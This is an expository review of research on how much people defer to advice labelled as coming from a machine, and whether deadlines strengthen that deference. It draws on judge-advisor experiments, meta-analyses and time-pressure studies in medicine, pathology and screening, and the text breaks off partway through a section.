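# Deference to machine-labelled advice under time pressure

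## How deference to advice is measured

People often treat advice differently when they believe it came from a machine, and they decide differently when they are short of time. These two effects may combine, so that hurried people rely on a machine more than they would on a person giving the same advice, but this hypothesis is still open. It matters most in jobs where people have to act on a machine's reading under a deadline.

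Emergency medicine is one of them. When an adult comes to hospital with chest pain, staff record an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. The American Heart Association recommends that a physician read it within 10 minutes, as Deutsch, Poroksy and colleagues (2023), in *Validity of Computer-interpreted "Normal" and "Otherwise Normal" ECG*, explain, and the ECG machine supplies a computer interpretation with the tracing. Suppose that a physician turns away from another patient, sees the words "Normal ECG", glances at the trace for a few seconds and hands it back. The software may be wrong. Karim, Helseth and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Detection of Occlusive Myocardial Infarction*, collected 42 patients with a proven heart attack whose tracings conventional software had called normal at least once. In 37 of them it had done so on the very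 first tracing. (They picked the patients for this reason, so the figure is no guide to how often the software errs.)

A physician's signature on a computer's reading of a trace doesn't show whether she deferred to the machine. She may have read the trace herself and agreed with the computer. She may have been too busy to check, and would have signed a colleague's note just as quickly. Or she may have accepted the reading because a computer produced it.

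### What counts as deference

Deference here means adopting advice in place of one's own judgment, regardless of how one feels about the advisor. A source label is what people are told about who or what produced the advice. It may be false, since experimenters often label advice written by people as coming from a machine.

Labelling advice as a machine's can make people defer to it more or less. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) coined the term *algorithm appreciation* for giving more weight to advice labelled as a machine's than to equal advice labelled as a person's. The opposite tendency has an older name, *algorithm aversion*. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) used it for choosing a human forecaster over a statistical model that forecasts better, and showed that people do this more after watching the model make mistakes. They measured aversion by having participants bet on a forecaster.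 In several of their studies, participants played a business school admissions officer and chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would decide their bonus. Other writers have since used the term for a general distrust of algorithms. Logg and colleagues object because the participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' studies who had not seen the model perform chose it more often than they chose a human.

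The concept of automation bias comes from separate research on cockpits and control rooms. It means acting on a machine's wrong output (an error of commission) or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it (an error of omission). A physician who sends home a heart-attack patient because a machine printed "normal" makes an error of omission. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka produced both kinds of error in the laboratory. Students tracked a target and watched gauges in a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that announced events and some without. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, compared with 0.18 of the same six for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although they knew that the gauges were always right and the aid was not.

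This is strong evidence that an aid can reduce attention, but much weaker evidence about the influence of the machine label, because the comparison was between an aid and no aid. A human co-pilot calling out the events might have had the same effect.

Overreliance is following wrong advice when one could have done better alone, so measuring it requires a baseline of unaided performance. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) included this baseline in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, which asked 120 medical students to prescribe from lists that each contained one dangerous error. With no software checking the prescriptions, the students missed the error in 49% of cases. When checking software was running but failed to raise an alert, they missed it in 78%. Only the 29-point difference should be attributed to the software, since the students would have missed many of these errors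 anyway. Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the term "over-reliance" because it presumes that reliance caused the error, when several other mechanisms can lead a person with computer support to the same mistake.

### Weight of advice

The signature on the ECG is uninformative because nobody knows what the physician would have concluded by herself. The judge-advisor task supplies the missing piece. A person answers a question, sees advice, and answers again. When the answers are numbers, the usual measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first answer to the advice that the person moves:

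$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{final}-\text{first}}{\text{advice}-\text{first}}$$

Someone who first answers 100, sees advice of 200 and settles on 150 has a weight of (150 − 100) / (200 − 100) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it outright. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2021) point out in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* that values can fall outside this range. In this example, a final answer of 80 gives −0.2, a move away from the advice, and a final answer of 220 gives 1.2, a move past it.

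In Logg and colleagues' first experiment, 202 people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph and then saw the same advice, 163 pounds, labelled as coming from either an algorithm or other people. The average weight of advice was 0.45 with the algorithm label and 0.30 with the other. At those averages, someone whose first guess was 143 pounds would move to 152 for the algorithm and 149 for other people.

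Deferring more would have made nearly everyone more accurate here, because the advised figure of 163 was only one pound below the correct answer. That figure was the average guess of 415 earlier participants. Even when the advisor is a single randomly chosen peer, a person who wants to be accurate should generally move about halfway towards the advice, but Logg and colleagues cite earlier work in which people moved only 30 to 35% of the way. Weight of advice measures how far people move, so whether a high value is a fault depends on how good the advice was.

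The ratio is undefined when the first answer equals the advice, because the denominator is zero. Researchers have to drop these cases, which excludes people who already agreed with the advice. When the first answer is close to the advice, a small change can produce a large weight. For example, a move from 198 to 204 on advice of 200 scores 3. To handle extreme values, Logg and colleagues set everything above 1 to 1 and everything below 0 to 0, while Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, discarded values above 2 or below −1.

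The method of calculation can change which source of advice appears to receive more deference. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) compares forecasts made with advice from a company's AI system and from a personal one. Fitting a single weight to all the rounds gives the company's system a higher weight than the personal one, 0.65 against 0.55. Averaging each participant's weight of advice, after dropping rounds with small gaps between the first forecast and the advice and cutting the ratios off at 0 and 1, puts the personal system slightly ahead, at 0.41 against 0.38. The pooled method gives more influence to rounds where the first forecast was far from the advice. The margins of error around the pooled weights overlap widely, so neither ranking deserves much confidence, but a reader comparing two experiments on deference should check that they calculated it the same way.

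An average can also combine different kinds of behaviour. A mean weight of 0.5 could come from everyone moving halfway towards the advice, or from half the group ignoring it and the other half adopting it completely. Vodrahalli and colleagues measured both how often people shifted and how far. When people dated paintings, 52% of responses shifted after advice labelled as AI and 46% after identical advice labelled as human. In a sarcasm-detection task the order reversed, with 34% shifting after the AI label and 40% after the human one. Among the responses that shifted, the size of the shift did not differ significantly between labels. In these tasks, at least, the label seems to have affected whether people used the advice at all.

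### Yes-or-no choices and stated trust

The ECG physician can only accept or reject the reading "normal", so her deference can't be measured by how far she moves toward the advice. For choices like hers, researchers use a follow rate, the share of trials on which the final choice matches the advice. This measure counts agreement as deference. Suppose a physician reads 100 tracings alone and agrees with the software on 70. After seeing its readings, she switches to them on 12 of the other 30 and changes nothing else. Her follow rate is 82%, but she had made 70 of those 82 matching choices before seeing the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) describes a companion measure, the switch fraction, which counts only the trials that began in disagreement. Her switch fraction is 12 out of 30, or 40%.

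Calculating a switch fraction requires a first answer, which 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed collected. But asking for a first answer makes people do some thinking of their own, which a deadline might otherwise have prevented. In the hospital, the printed reading is there from the start. An experiment can also show the advice from the start and still isolate the effect of the label if it assigns people to labels at random. Coincidental agreement will then be about equal in the two groups, so a difference in their follow rates will reflect the label.

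Asking people how much they trust the advisor is simpler, but it doesn't measure how much they defer to the advice. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed chest X-rays and written advice to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians from internal and emergency medicine. Human experts had written all the advice, but the label credited it either to an AI system or to an experienced radiologist. The radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought an AI had produced it, which on its own would suggest algorithm aversion. However, the label made no significant difference to the accuracy of their diagnoses, and wrong advice lowered accuracy under both labels.

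Stated trust and actual deference are only loosely related. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between participants' scores on a trust questionnaire and their tendency to follow an AI system's recommendations, so the scores account for about 18% of the variation in following. Skitka's students thought the aid's instructions were right about 82% of the time, below the true figure of 94%, and still obeyed most of the wrong ones. One reason for the gap is that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload, as Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*. A rushed person can follow a machine she does not much trust because she has no time to check it. If deadlines work this way, they will increase deference without changing stated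 trust.

### Separating the label from the deadline

A test of the label's effect keeps the advice identical and changes only what people believe about its source. Bogert and colleagues asked people to count the faces in a crowd and gave everyone the same suggested count for a given picture, attributed either to "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or to the average guess of 5,000 other people. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that participants went along with chatbot advisors 83% of the time and with human advisors 65% of the time. But the chatbots and humans each argued in their own words during live conversations, so the difference could come from the chatbots arguing better, from participants knowing they were talking to a machine, or from both.

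Even in a clean test, the result depends on which human source the algorithm is compared with. That source might be "another participant", "5,000 other people" or "an experienced radiologist", and people may defer to machine-labelled advice more than to advice from one of these sources but less than to advice from another.

Adding time pressure, meaning a deadline or workload that leaves less time than people would choose to take, makes it possible to confuse three claims. It may be that the machine label raises deference. It may be that a deadline raises deference, whoever the advice is supposed to come from. Neither of these amounts to the hypothesis about hurried people and machines, which is that a deadline raises deference *more* when the advice carries the machine label, and which researchers have rarely tested. Invented follow rates show the difference:

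| | No deadline | Deadline | Rise under the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human label | 40% | 50% | 10 points |
| Machine label | 45% | 70% | 25 points |

The deadline adds 10 points to deference under the human label and 25 under the machine label. The 15-point difference between these increases is the label-by-deadline interaction. Subtracting down the columns also gives 15, because the machine label adds 5 points without a deadline and 20 with one.

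Measuring the interaction requires all four cells. An experiment that gives only machine-labelled advice, with and without a deadline, fills in only the bottom row. If deference rises from 45% to 70%, the experiment cannot show whether it would have risen as much with human-labelled advice. The machine-and-deadline cell can also be the highest without any interaction. If deference went from 40% to 60% in the human row and from 50% to 70% in the machine row, both the label and the deadline would raise deference, but the interaction would be zero because the deadline would add 20 points in each row.

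The size of an interaction can also depend on the scale. Suppose the rate of following advice rises from 10% to 20% in the human row and from 40% to 60% in the machine row. The machine row gains 10 percentage points more. But the odds (the chance of following divided by the chance of not following) grow by the same factor in both rows, 2.25, so a statistical model that works in odds, as many models of yes-or-no choices do, would show no interaction. The example in the table shows an interaction in odds as well, since they grow by a factor of 1.5 under the human label and about 2.9 under the machine label.

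Detecting an interaction takes a large sample, because the estimate combines the sampling error of all four cells. If each participant made a single choice and the true rates were those in the table, the experiment would need about 330 people per cell, some 1,300 in all, for an 80% chance of a statistically significant interaction. About 60 per cell would be enough to detect the average effect of the deadline. The 15-point interaction in the table is also a generous assumption. When Bogert and colleagues varied the label together with the difficulty of the task, the extra weight people gave the algorithm on hard pictures was about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. A small experiment that finds no interaction between label and deadline may therefore have had little chance of detecting one.

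## What the machine label does when there is no hurry

In the invented follow rates above, the machine label adds 5 points to deference when nobody is rushed. In real experiments without a deadline, the label has raised deference by more than that in some cases and clearly lowered it in others. Much of the difference depends on whether participants had seen the machine make mistakes, which human they compared it with, how hard the question was, and what kind of decision it concerned.

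### After people have seen the machine err

Dietvorst and colleagues suspected that people reject good statistical models because they forgive human mistakes more readily than a machine's. A driver who abandons her usual route and arrives late will probably forgive herself, but if a GPS sent her that way, she may stop trusting it in traffic.

They tested this in five studies with between 206 and 1,036 participants. In the first, 361 people forecast how well business school applicants would do. One group practised on 15 applicants and learned after each forecast how the applicant had done. Another group saw the model's forecasts for 15 applicants along with the results, a third saw both sets of forecasts, and a fourth had no practice. Everyone then faced 10 more applicants and chose once, for all ten, whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's. Each forecast within 5 percentiles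 of the true result earned $1.

The model forecast better than people in every study, but watching it forecast made people less willing to use it, even when they had also seen it outperform the human. This also happened when the alternative was another participant's forecasts instead of their own.

These results apply to people who get feedback, which many jobs rarely provide. An emergency physician who sends a patient home may never find out that the ECG software was wrong. The studies also gave people an all-or-nothing choice, so they don't show how much weight people give a machine they have seen fail. Someone who won't rely on a model for all ten forecasts might still move a third of the way towards its advice on each one.

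The third crowd-counting experiment by Bogert and colleagues measured something similar. Half of the suggested counts were correct and half were double the true number. Participants gave bad suggestions 0.11 less weight than good ones when the advice was labelled as coming from a crowd, and more than 0.14 less when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm. People seem to penalise an algorithm more than a crowd for advice that looks wrong, although the difference is small and its margin of error almost includes zero.

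### Before anyone has seen it err

Logg and colleagues studied people who had no record of the algorithm's performance. Their weight-guessing experiment might have favoured the algorithm because guessing pounds from a photograph seems to call for calculation, so they next tested matters of taste. They had 215 people forecast where ten songs would place on the Billboard Hot 100, and 286 people predict how attractive and funny one stranger would find another. The algorithm label raised the weight of advice by 0.16 for the songs and 0.12 for the predictions about strangers. Both labels were true, since the "algorithm" averaged the answers of earlier participants.

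Specialists did not expect this. Logg and colleagues showed the matchmaking materials to 119 researchers, recruited largely through the mailing list of a judgment and decision making society, and offered a prize for accurate predictions. On average, the researchers predicted that the *human* label would have the larger effect, by 0.14.

The preference also held in a direct comparison. When 52 students could choose to see advice from either an algorithm or another participant, 39 chose the algorithm.

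The preference for the algorithm weakened when the alternative was the participant's own judgment. In an experiment with 403 people, the task was to rank a US state by its number of departing airline passengers, with a bonus for accuracy. When the choice was between an algorithm's estimate and another participant's, 88% staked their bonus on the algorithm. When it was between the algorithm's estimate and their own, 66% did. Confidence in the algorithm was about the same in both groups, so the drop seems to reflect people's confidence in their own judgment. Participants chose before they saw any information about the state, and someone who has already worked out an answer may be less willing to give it up.

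Logg and colleagues compared 70 professional forecasters who worked in US national security with 301 online participants from the general public. All of them guessed a person's weight and then forecast three events, including whether Britain would formally start leaving the EU by a given date. The online participants relied more on advice when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm, while the professionals relied little on advice from any source. The two groups were about equally accurate with human-labelled advice, but the professionals were less accurate than the public with algorithm-labelled advice because they ignored so much of it.

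This matters for the hypothesis about hurried people, because those who act on machine readings under time pressure are mostly professionals. But one small sample of security analysts can't show how professionals in general behave. All but three of the 70 analysts were men, and they differed from the online group in many ways besides expertise. The physicians studied by Gaube and colleagues did not disregard advice as the analysts did, since wrong advice lowered their accuracy regardless of its label.

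People can prefer an algorithm's advice and still use it too little. In a further experiment with 671 people, Logg and colleagues told participants where the advice came from. The human advice was one randomly chosen person's estimate, and the algorithm's advice combined the estimates of 314 people. To be accurate, participants should have moved about halfway towards the single person's estimate and nearly all the way towards the algorithm's. They moved 24% of the way towards the person's estimate and 34% towards the algorithm's, so they underused both, the algorithm by a wider margin.

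### Harder questions

People have a reason to rely on any advisor when a question is hard. Bogert and colleagues asked whether difficulty increases reliance on an algorithm more than on other advisors. They ran three experiments with about 1,500 participants in total and registered their hypotheses in advance.

In the first experiment, each participant saw only one label. On easy pictures, suggestions received about 0.11 more weight under the algorithm label than under the crowd label. Harder pictures raised the weight of crowd-labelled advice by about 0.13 and of algorithm-labelled advice by about 0.17. The difference between these increases, 0.036, is the interaction between label and difficulty, so most of the effect of difficulty was the same under both labels.

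In the second experiment, the same people saw both labels. The algorithm's advantage on easy pictures shrank to 0.03, which could be due to chance, and the interaction was 0.038. In the third experiment, which mixed in the misleading suggestions, the interaction was 0.037. Each of these interaction estimates only narrowly passes the usual test of significance, but chance is unlikely to produce nearly the same number three times.

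Other findings conflict with this. In the weight-guessing experiment by Logg and colleagues, people who found the task harder did not rely more on either source, and Bogert and colleagues cite earlier work in which difficulty reduced reliance on algorithms. They argue that their test is better because they varied difficulty directly and more strongly. This is a fair criticism of the weight-guessing result, which depends on how hard people happened to find a single photograph.

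A deadline makes most tasks harder, but difficulty is an imperfect stand-in for time pressure because participants in these experiments took longer over the hard pictures, which a deadline would prevent. If the two did work alike, the label-by-deadline interaction would be positive but small, around 0.04 on the weight-of-advice scale. The results suggest a reason to expect an interaction with deadlines, but the experiments did not test for one.

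In a side result of the first experiment, people who received algorithm-labelled advice spent slightly less time per picture over the whole session than people who received crowd-labelled advice. The two groups had not differed on the first picture, before any advice arrived. The evidence is weak (p = 0.045), but people may hurry because they have a machine to rely on. Haste would then be partly a result of the label, as well as something that changes the label's effect.

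The label had a larger effect in a study of word puzzles. Bogert, Lauharatanahirun and Schecter (2022), in *Human preferences toward algorithmic advice in a word association task*, gave 154 people 18 items from the remote associates test. A typical item gives three words, "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake", and asks for a fourth that goes with all of them ("cheese"). In this judge-advisor task, half the advice was right. Participants changed their answer on 31% of trials when told the advice came from an algorithm and on 18% when told it came from other people. They also reported more confidence in their final answers under the algorithm label.

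The same study is less convincing on accuracy. The algorithm group ended with 66.5% of answers correct and the other group with 79.7%, and the authors conclude that people using algorithmic advice were less likely to find the solution. But the counts they report imply that the algorithm group was already behind on first answers, with about 59% correct against 73%. Accuracy then rose by 7 or 8 points in both groups, so the label does not appear to have made the advice less useful.

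The algorithm group also had more wrong first answers to change, which accounts for part of the gap between 31% and 18%. Among wrong first answers, the algorithm group changed about 68% and the other group about 60%. In the paper's statistical model, which adjusts for whether the first answer was right, the algorithm label still nearly doubles the odds of a change. The label probably increased deference here, but by less than the raw percentages suggest.

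### Which human, and which machine

In almost all of these experiments, the human advisors were ordinary participants. In *Who is the Expert?*, Hou and Jung (2021) reviewed how earlier studies had described their human and machine advisors. Studies that found algorithm aversion had mostly compared the machine with a physician, a financial expert or "a very well qualified person", while those that found algorithm appreciation had compared it with other participants or members of the public.

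They then tried to produce both results with one task. Participants estimated things like the length of a line or how many people out of 100 would find one painting more creative than another. The advice was always the participant's own first answer plus or minus a random amount between 6 and 9, so neither source could seem wiser just by giving advice closer to that answer.

In the first experiment, the human source was another online worker and the machine was an AI with a name like "Galaxy II Artificial Intelligence System". Participants learned that both had outscored most people in an earlier experiment, and the AI had more influence. In the second experiment, the human source was a group of experts with years of experience in art education, and the machine was an algorithm that pooled several online workers' answers. This time the experts had more influence, by almost exactly the same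 margin as the AI had in the first experiment.

| Study and task | Human source | Weight, machine label | Weight, human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logg and colleagues, song rankings | 275 participants | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Logg and colleagues, matchmaking | 48 people | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Logg and colleagues, body weight | One participant | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Hou and Jung, mixed estimates | One online worker with a good record | 0.57 | 0.45 |
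| Hou and Jung, mixed estimates | Group of experts | 0.45 | 0.58 |

Hou and Jung attribute the reversal to perceived expertise. On a scale from 3 to 21, participants' ratings of the human's expertise rose from 12.4 in the first experiment to 16.6 in the second, while their ratings of the machine's fell from 15.4 to 13.2. Once they took these ratings into account, the label had no detectable effect of its own. However, participants gave the ratings after receiving the advice, so some may have rated a source as expert because they had just followed it.

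The samples were also small. Each experiment began with 120 people, but only 47 and 36 passed the checks for attention and plausible answers. Hou and Jung had set these rules in advance because many online participants in a pilot dragged the sliders at random. Even so, the results describe only the most careful third of participants.

The first experiment shows something further. Both sources had the same track record on paper, and people still moved further towards the AI. Unless the grand name did the work, the word "AI" must have carried an assumption of competence that "another worker" did not. (What people assume about machines is the subject of a later section.)

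### Averages over hundreds of experiments

Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many earlier studies, appeared in 2025. Both express each result as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores:

$$d=\frac{\text{average for machine}-\text{average for human}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

Dividing the difference between the averages by the standard deviation gives *d*, which makes it possible to combine a study that measured weight of advice with one that used a seven-point rating. A negative *d* means people favoured the human. In the first experiment by Logg and colleagues, the averages were 0.45 and 0.30 and the standard deviation was about 0.36, so *d* was 0.15 / 0.36, or about 0.42.

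*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 effect sizes from 76,142 people and found an average *d* of −0.21. If the weight of advice varied as much as in the experiment above, the machine label would lower it by about 0.08. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one judging the human source would respond more favourably about 56% of the time.

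Effects vary widely around the average. The published output, *Descriptive Statistics*, puts the effect that a new study might expect to find between −1.20 and 0.78, or from severe aversion to strong appreciation. The human benchmark accounts for some of this variation. Effects averaged −0.27 in studies that compared the machine with an expert and 0.01 in those that compared it with a non-expert. Four in five of the effect sizes came from comparisons with experts, so the overall average mostly describes how machines fare against experts. This fits what Hou and Jung found in the laboratory, though studies with expert benchmarks may also differ from the rest in other ways.

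The AI's degree of autonomy also seems to matter. Zehnle and colleagues found an average of −0.28 when the AI had extensive autonomy and −0.05, which was not distinguishable from zero, when its autonomy was limited. The figure for advice that a person can overrule is presumably closer to −0.05.

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a capability–personalization framework to explain when each tendency appears. Under this framework, people appreciate AI only when they see it as more capable than humans at the task and feel no need for personal treatment. If either condition fails, they are expected to prefer a human. Qin and colleagues tested this on 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. The average *d* was 0.27 where both conditions held and −0.50 elsewhere.

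MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) gives examples of tasks where people favour AI, such as fraud detection and sorting large datasets, and where they resist it, such as therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis. Jackson Lu, who co-wrote the research it describes, says people resist because they want to see themselves as unique and doubt that a machine can grasp their particular situation.

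The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* counts against a simpler theory that people like machines for analytical work. Thirteen coders rated how much logical reasoning each of 93 decision contexts involved, and tasks that were analytical and impersonal still averaged −0.20. The framework does better, but it predicts averages, not individual studies. In one version of the analysis, which left out eight outlying results, the 80% prediction range for contexts that met both conditions ran from −0.14 to 0.67, so some of those studies should still find mild aversion.

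The framework is difficult to apply to deference because many of the pooled studies asked how people feel about being judged, interviewed or treated by a machine. A patient with chest pain may well want a human doctor who sees her as an individual, but the physician reading her ECG is not the one being treated. For people who take advice about someone else's case, perceived capability probably matters more and the need for personal treatment less. The pooled figures do not separate the two roles.

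The results also vary with the type of outcome, and the reviews disagree on how. Zehnle and colleagues found the strongest aversion in people's feelings (−0.31) and the weakest in their judgments of qualities such as competence (−0.11). Measures of behaviour averaged −0.14 and all other measures −0.23, a difference that could be due to chance. Qin and colleagues found stronger appreciation in attitudes than in behaviour. They also found more appreciation for physical robots than for algorithms, whereas in Zehnle and colleagues' review robots drew the most negative reactions of all (−0.83, from only 13 effect sizes).

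Both reviews found results more favourable to the machine when each participant was given only one source than when the same participants judged both the human and the machine. Zehnle and colleagues found an average of −0.19 with one source and −0.38 with both. Seeing both sources may prompt people to think about what a human offers that a machine doesn't. A physician with a printed reading and no colleague nearby has only one source, and aversion is weaker in that situation.

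Aversion has also faded over time. In the analysis by Zehnle and colleagues, studies from 2015 to 2019 averaged −0.42 and those from 2020 onwards averaged −0.12. For judgments of competence and similar qualities, the recent average is 0.02. The newest studies in the analysis date from 2023, so it covers little of the period in which chatbots became an everyday tool.

Neither team coded time pressure or task difficulty as a moderator, meaning a feature of the studies that might change the size of the effect. Qin and colleagues tested the physical form of the AI, the type of outcome, the study's design and quality, and characteristics of the sample and country. Zehnle and colleagues added the stakes of the task, how objective it was and whether the AI explained itself, among other features. The two reviews are therefore evidence about the label on its own, and don't show whether a deadline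 would strengthen or weaken its effect.

### Advice from language models

Most of the pooled studies presented the machine as an algorithm that issued a number or a verdict. Language models also give reasons in fluent prose, which lets people judge the advice itself. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) tested how much this matters in ethics, an unpromising subject for machine advice. The study used 20 dilemmas from a *New York Times* advice column and compared the answers of its author, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, with answers from GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. The model was given one of Appiah's replies as a guide to style.

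The 642 participants fell into three groups. The first saw only the dilemmas and chose to hear from an AI rather than a human expert 27.4% of the time. The second read both answers with the sources disclosed and preferred the AI's answer 46.8% of the time. The third read both answers with the sources hidden and preferred the AI's answer 53.7% of the time.

The last two figures give the effect of the label, because those groups read identical texts and answered the same question. Disclosure lowered the AI's figure by 7 points. The 19-point rise from the first group to the second is harder to interpret. The authors attribute it to people seeing how good the advice was, but they acknowledge that the question also changed, from whose advice participants would prefer to receive to which answer was more useful.

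If the paper is right, experience made people warmer towards the machine, the reverse of what Dietvorst and colleagues found. One explanation is that ethical dilemmas, unlike forecasts, have no correct answer to check the advice against, so participants saw the model argue well and never saw it proved wrong. They were also rating advice for a stranger who had written to a newspaper, so the study measures which advice they preferred, not whether they would defer to it.

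*Trusting the AI rather than the expert?* (Wunderlich, Reis and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring deference. Just before the 2024 Olympics, 273 people estimated each team's chance of winning in 70 football, handball and hockey matches. Many of them were involved in those sports. For most matches, they first saw a probability credited to an AI or to a human expert. The researchers had made up these figures, setting some a little too high and others a little too low, with the two versions about 15 percentage points apart.

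Estimates averaged 4.75 points higher with high figures than with low ones, about a third of the gap between the figures. The effect was 1.3 points larger under the AI label, a difference that was not statistically significant. The label may still have had an effect, because an advantage as large as the ones Logg and colleagues found would be roughly 2 points here, well within the margin of error. The result is evidence against a strong aversion to the AI label, even though the human was an expert and some aversion would be expected from the reviews.

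Participants were also slightly more confident in their estimates when the figure came from the AI. Yet when asked afterwards which source had helped most, 29% named the expert and 17% the AI, while 51% thought neither had helped. This last group had also moved their estimates towards the figures.

None of these experiments set out to study people in a hurry, and common research practice tends to remove them. In the pilot for the ethics study, Meincke and colleagues discarded 62 responses because they came within 20 seconds of the dilemma appearing. MBA students, who took part unpaid outside class, gave 46 of them. Discarding quick answers is a sensible guard against careless participants, but it also excludes people who read fast and took the advice because they were in a hurry.

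## What a deadline does to the use of machine advice

Some researchers discard quick answers, which keeps hurried people out of their experiments. Others deliberately hurry participants, usually by putting a countdown on the screen beside the machine's advice. Most of these experiments include no human advisor, so they can show whether hurried people use a machine's advice more, less or more carelessly, but not whether they prefer it to a person's advice.

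Some experiments found that people relied more on machine advice under a deadline, some found no reliable change, and in one, people followed good advice less often. Much of the disagreement seems to come from differences in how reliable the advice was, whether it arrived before or after people had formed their own answer, how long it took to use, and whether they could decline to look at it.

### Reliable and unreliable aids

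Time pressure can make people more accurate when they use a very reliable aid, according to the summary of Rice and Keller (2009) in *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013). Operators who had enough time tended to ignore the aid's recommendations and did worse than the aid would have done alone, while those under time pressure tended to comply and did as well as the aid or better.

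A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose an aid classifies 95 of 100 images correctly. An unhurried operator overrules it on 15 images, 12 that it had right and 3 that it had wrong, so she scores 95 − 12 + 3 = 86. In a hurry, she overrules it on only 5 images, 4 that it had right and 1 that it had wrong, so her score rises to 95 − 4 + 1 = 92. If the aid were right on only 60 of the 100 images, overruling it less often would pull her score down towards 60.

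*Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* describes an experiment in which participants looked for targets in a simulated drone task with an automated aid. The experiment varied the aid's reliability and the time available. Participants under time pressure were more likely to depend on the aid, which helped their overall performance when the aid was highly reliable.

The benefit also depends on how hard the task is. The 2013 study varied both search difficulty and time pressure, and found that rushing people helped less when the targets were easy to find. This makes sense, since someone who can see the target for herself gains little from deferring.

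*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* found that people also relied more on automation under time pressure when deciding whether two images showed the same face. Passport officers do this task with target times of 40 to 70 seconds per passenger. The severity of the deadline matters in unaided face matching, according to earlier work reviewed in the paper. In one experiment, people who saw the faces for 0.2 seconds were right about 60% of the time, while those who had 2 seconds did about as well as those with no limit, at nearly 90%. Other experiments found lower accuracy at 2 seconds than at 8, 10 or 30. Two experiments described as using time pressure may therefore have put people under very different amounts of it.

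Time pressure doesn't always produce the gain that Rice and Keller found. In two luggage-screening experiments, people had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect an X-ray image, working alone or with an aid of high or low reliability. The shorter limit never improved overall performance. People with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done by itself, so they evidently still overruled good advice when they had half the time.

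### Pathologists with a ten-second timer

Few of these experiments used people with a professional stake in the task. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, recruited 28 people who work with tissue samples, 25 of them pathologists. They estimated what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. Pathologists make this estimate routinely and often disagree about it. Errors can cause harm, because a molecular test on a sample with too few tumour cells may miss a mutation.

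Participants made estimates for 20 images alone and, two weeks later, for the same 20 with a prediction from a real AI model. The model was highly accurate on about half of the images. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second timer. After 7.5 seconds, the image and the AI's prediction blurred, but participants could still enter an answer after the timer ran out.

Rosbach and colleagues measured alignment with the AI as follows:

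$$\text{alignment}=\frac{|\text{final}-\text{first}|}{|\text{final}-\text{AI}|+|\text{final}-\text{first}|}$$

Alignment averaged 0.49 without the timer and 0.55 with it. A one-sided test gives p = 0.005, and a two-sided test would give about 0.009, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

The measure itself is more open to doubt, because alignment ignores the direction of a change. It equals the weight of advice when the final estimate falls between the first one and the AI's, but the two differ outside that range. A pathologist who first says 40%, sees 60% from the AI and ends at 30% has moved away from the advice, so her weight of advice is −0.5, but her alignment is still positive, at 0.25.

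Inconsistent estimates can therefore be mistaken for reliance on the AI. Suppose a pathologist ignores the AI's estimate of 60%, but her second estimate is 5 points above or below her original 40%. Her alignment would average about 0.21, or about 0.38 if her estimates varied by 10 points. Rushed estimates probably vary more, and half of the first estimates were also made under the timer. Some of the rise in alignment from 0.49 to 0.55 may reflect this variation, so the experiment suggests, but does not establish, that the deadline increased reliance.

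Rosbach and colleagues expected pathologists to accept a wrong AI estimate more readily when it resembled their own earlier mistake, and expected a deadline to strengthen this tendency. The first expectation held. Among wrong final estimates, the further the AI's figure lay from the pathologist's first estimate, the further the final estimate ended up from the AI's figure. But the coefficient for this relationship was lower with the timer (0.56) than without it (0.65), contrary to the second expectation. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that rushed pathologists accept the AI's figure whether or not it agrees with their own. This is plausible, although they did not test the difference between the two coefficients.

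They also suggest that a deadline lowers confidence, which makes people rely on the machine. Their data give this little support, because average confidence on a scale from 1 to 5 was 3.65 without the timer and 3.63 with it.

Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that a countdown on every image is unlike the pressure in a pathology department, which comes from the number of specimens waiting. Snyder, Keppler and Leider (2026) studied that kind of pressure and found that heavy queues made people use an algorithm more but did not always make them work faster. If people had used the algorithm purely as a shortcut, they should have worked faster. They may have kept checking its advice, or spent the time they saved on absorbing it.

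### Advice before or after one's own answer

The pathologists had given their first estimates two weeks earlier, and they saw the AI's estimate as soon as they returned to an image. In other experiments, people answer immediately before they see the advice, and a deadline may have a different effect there.

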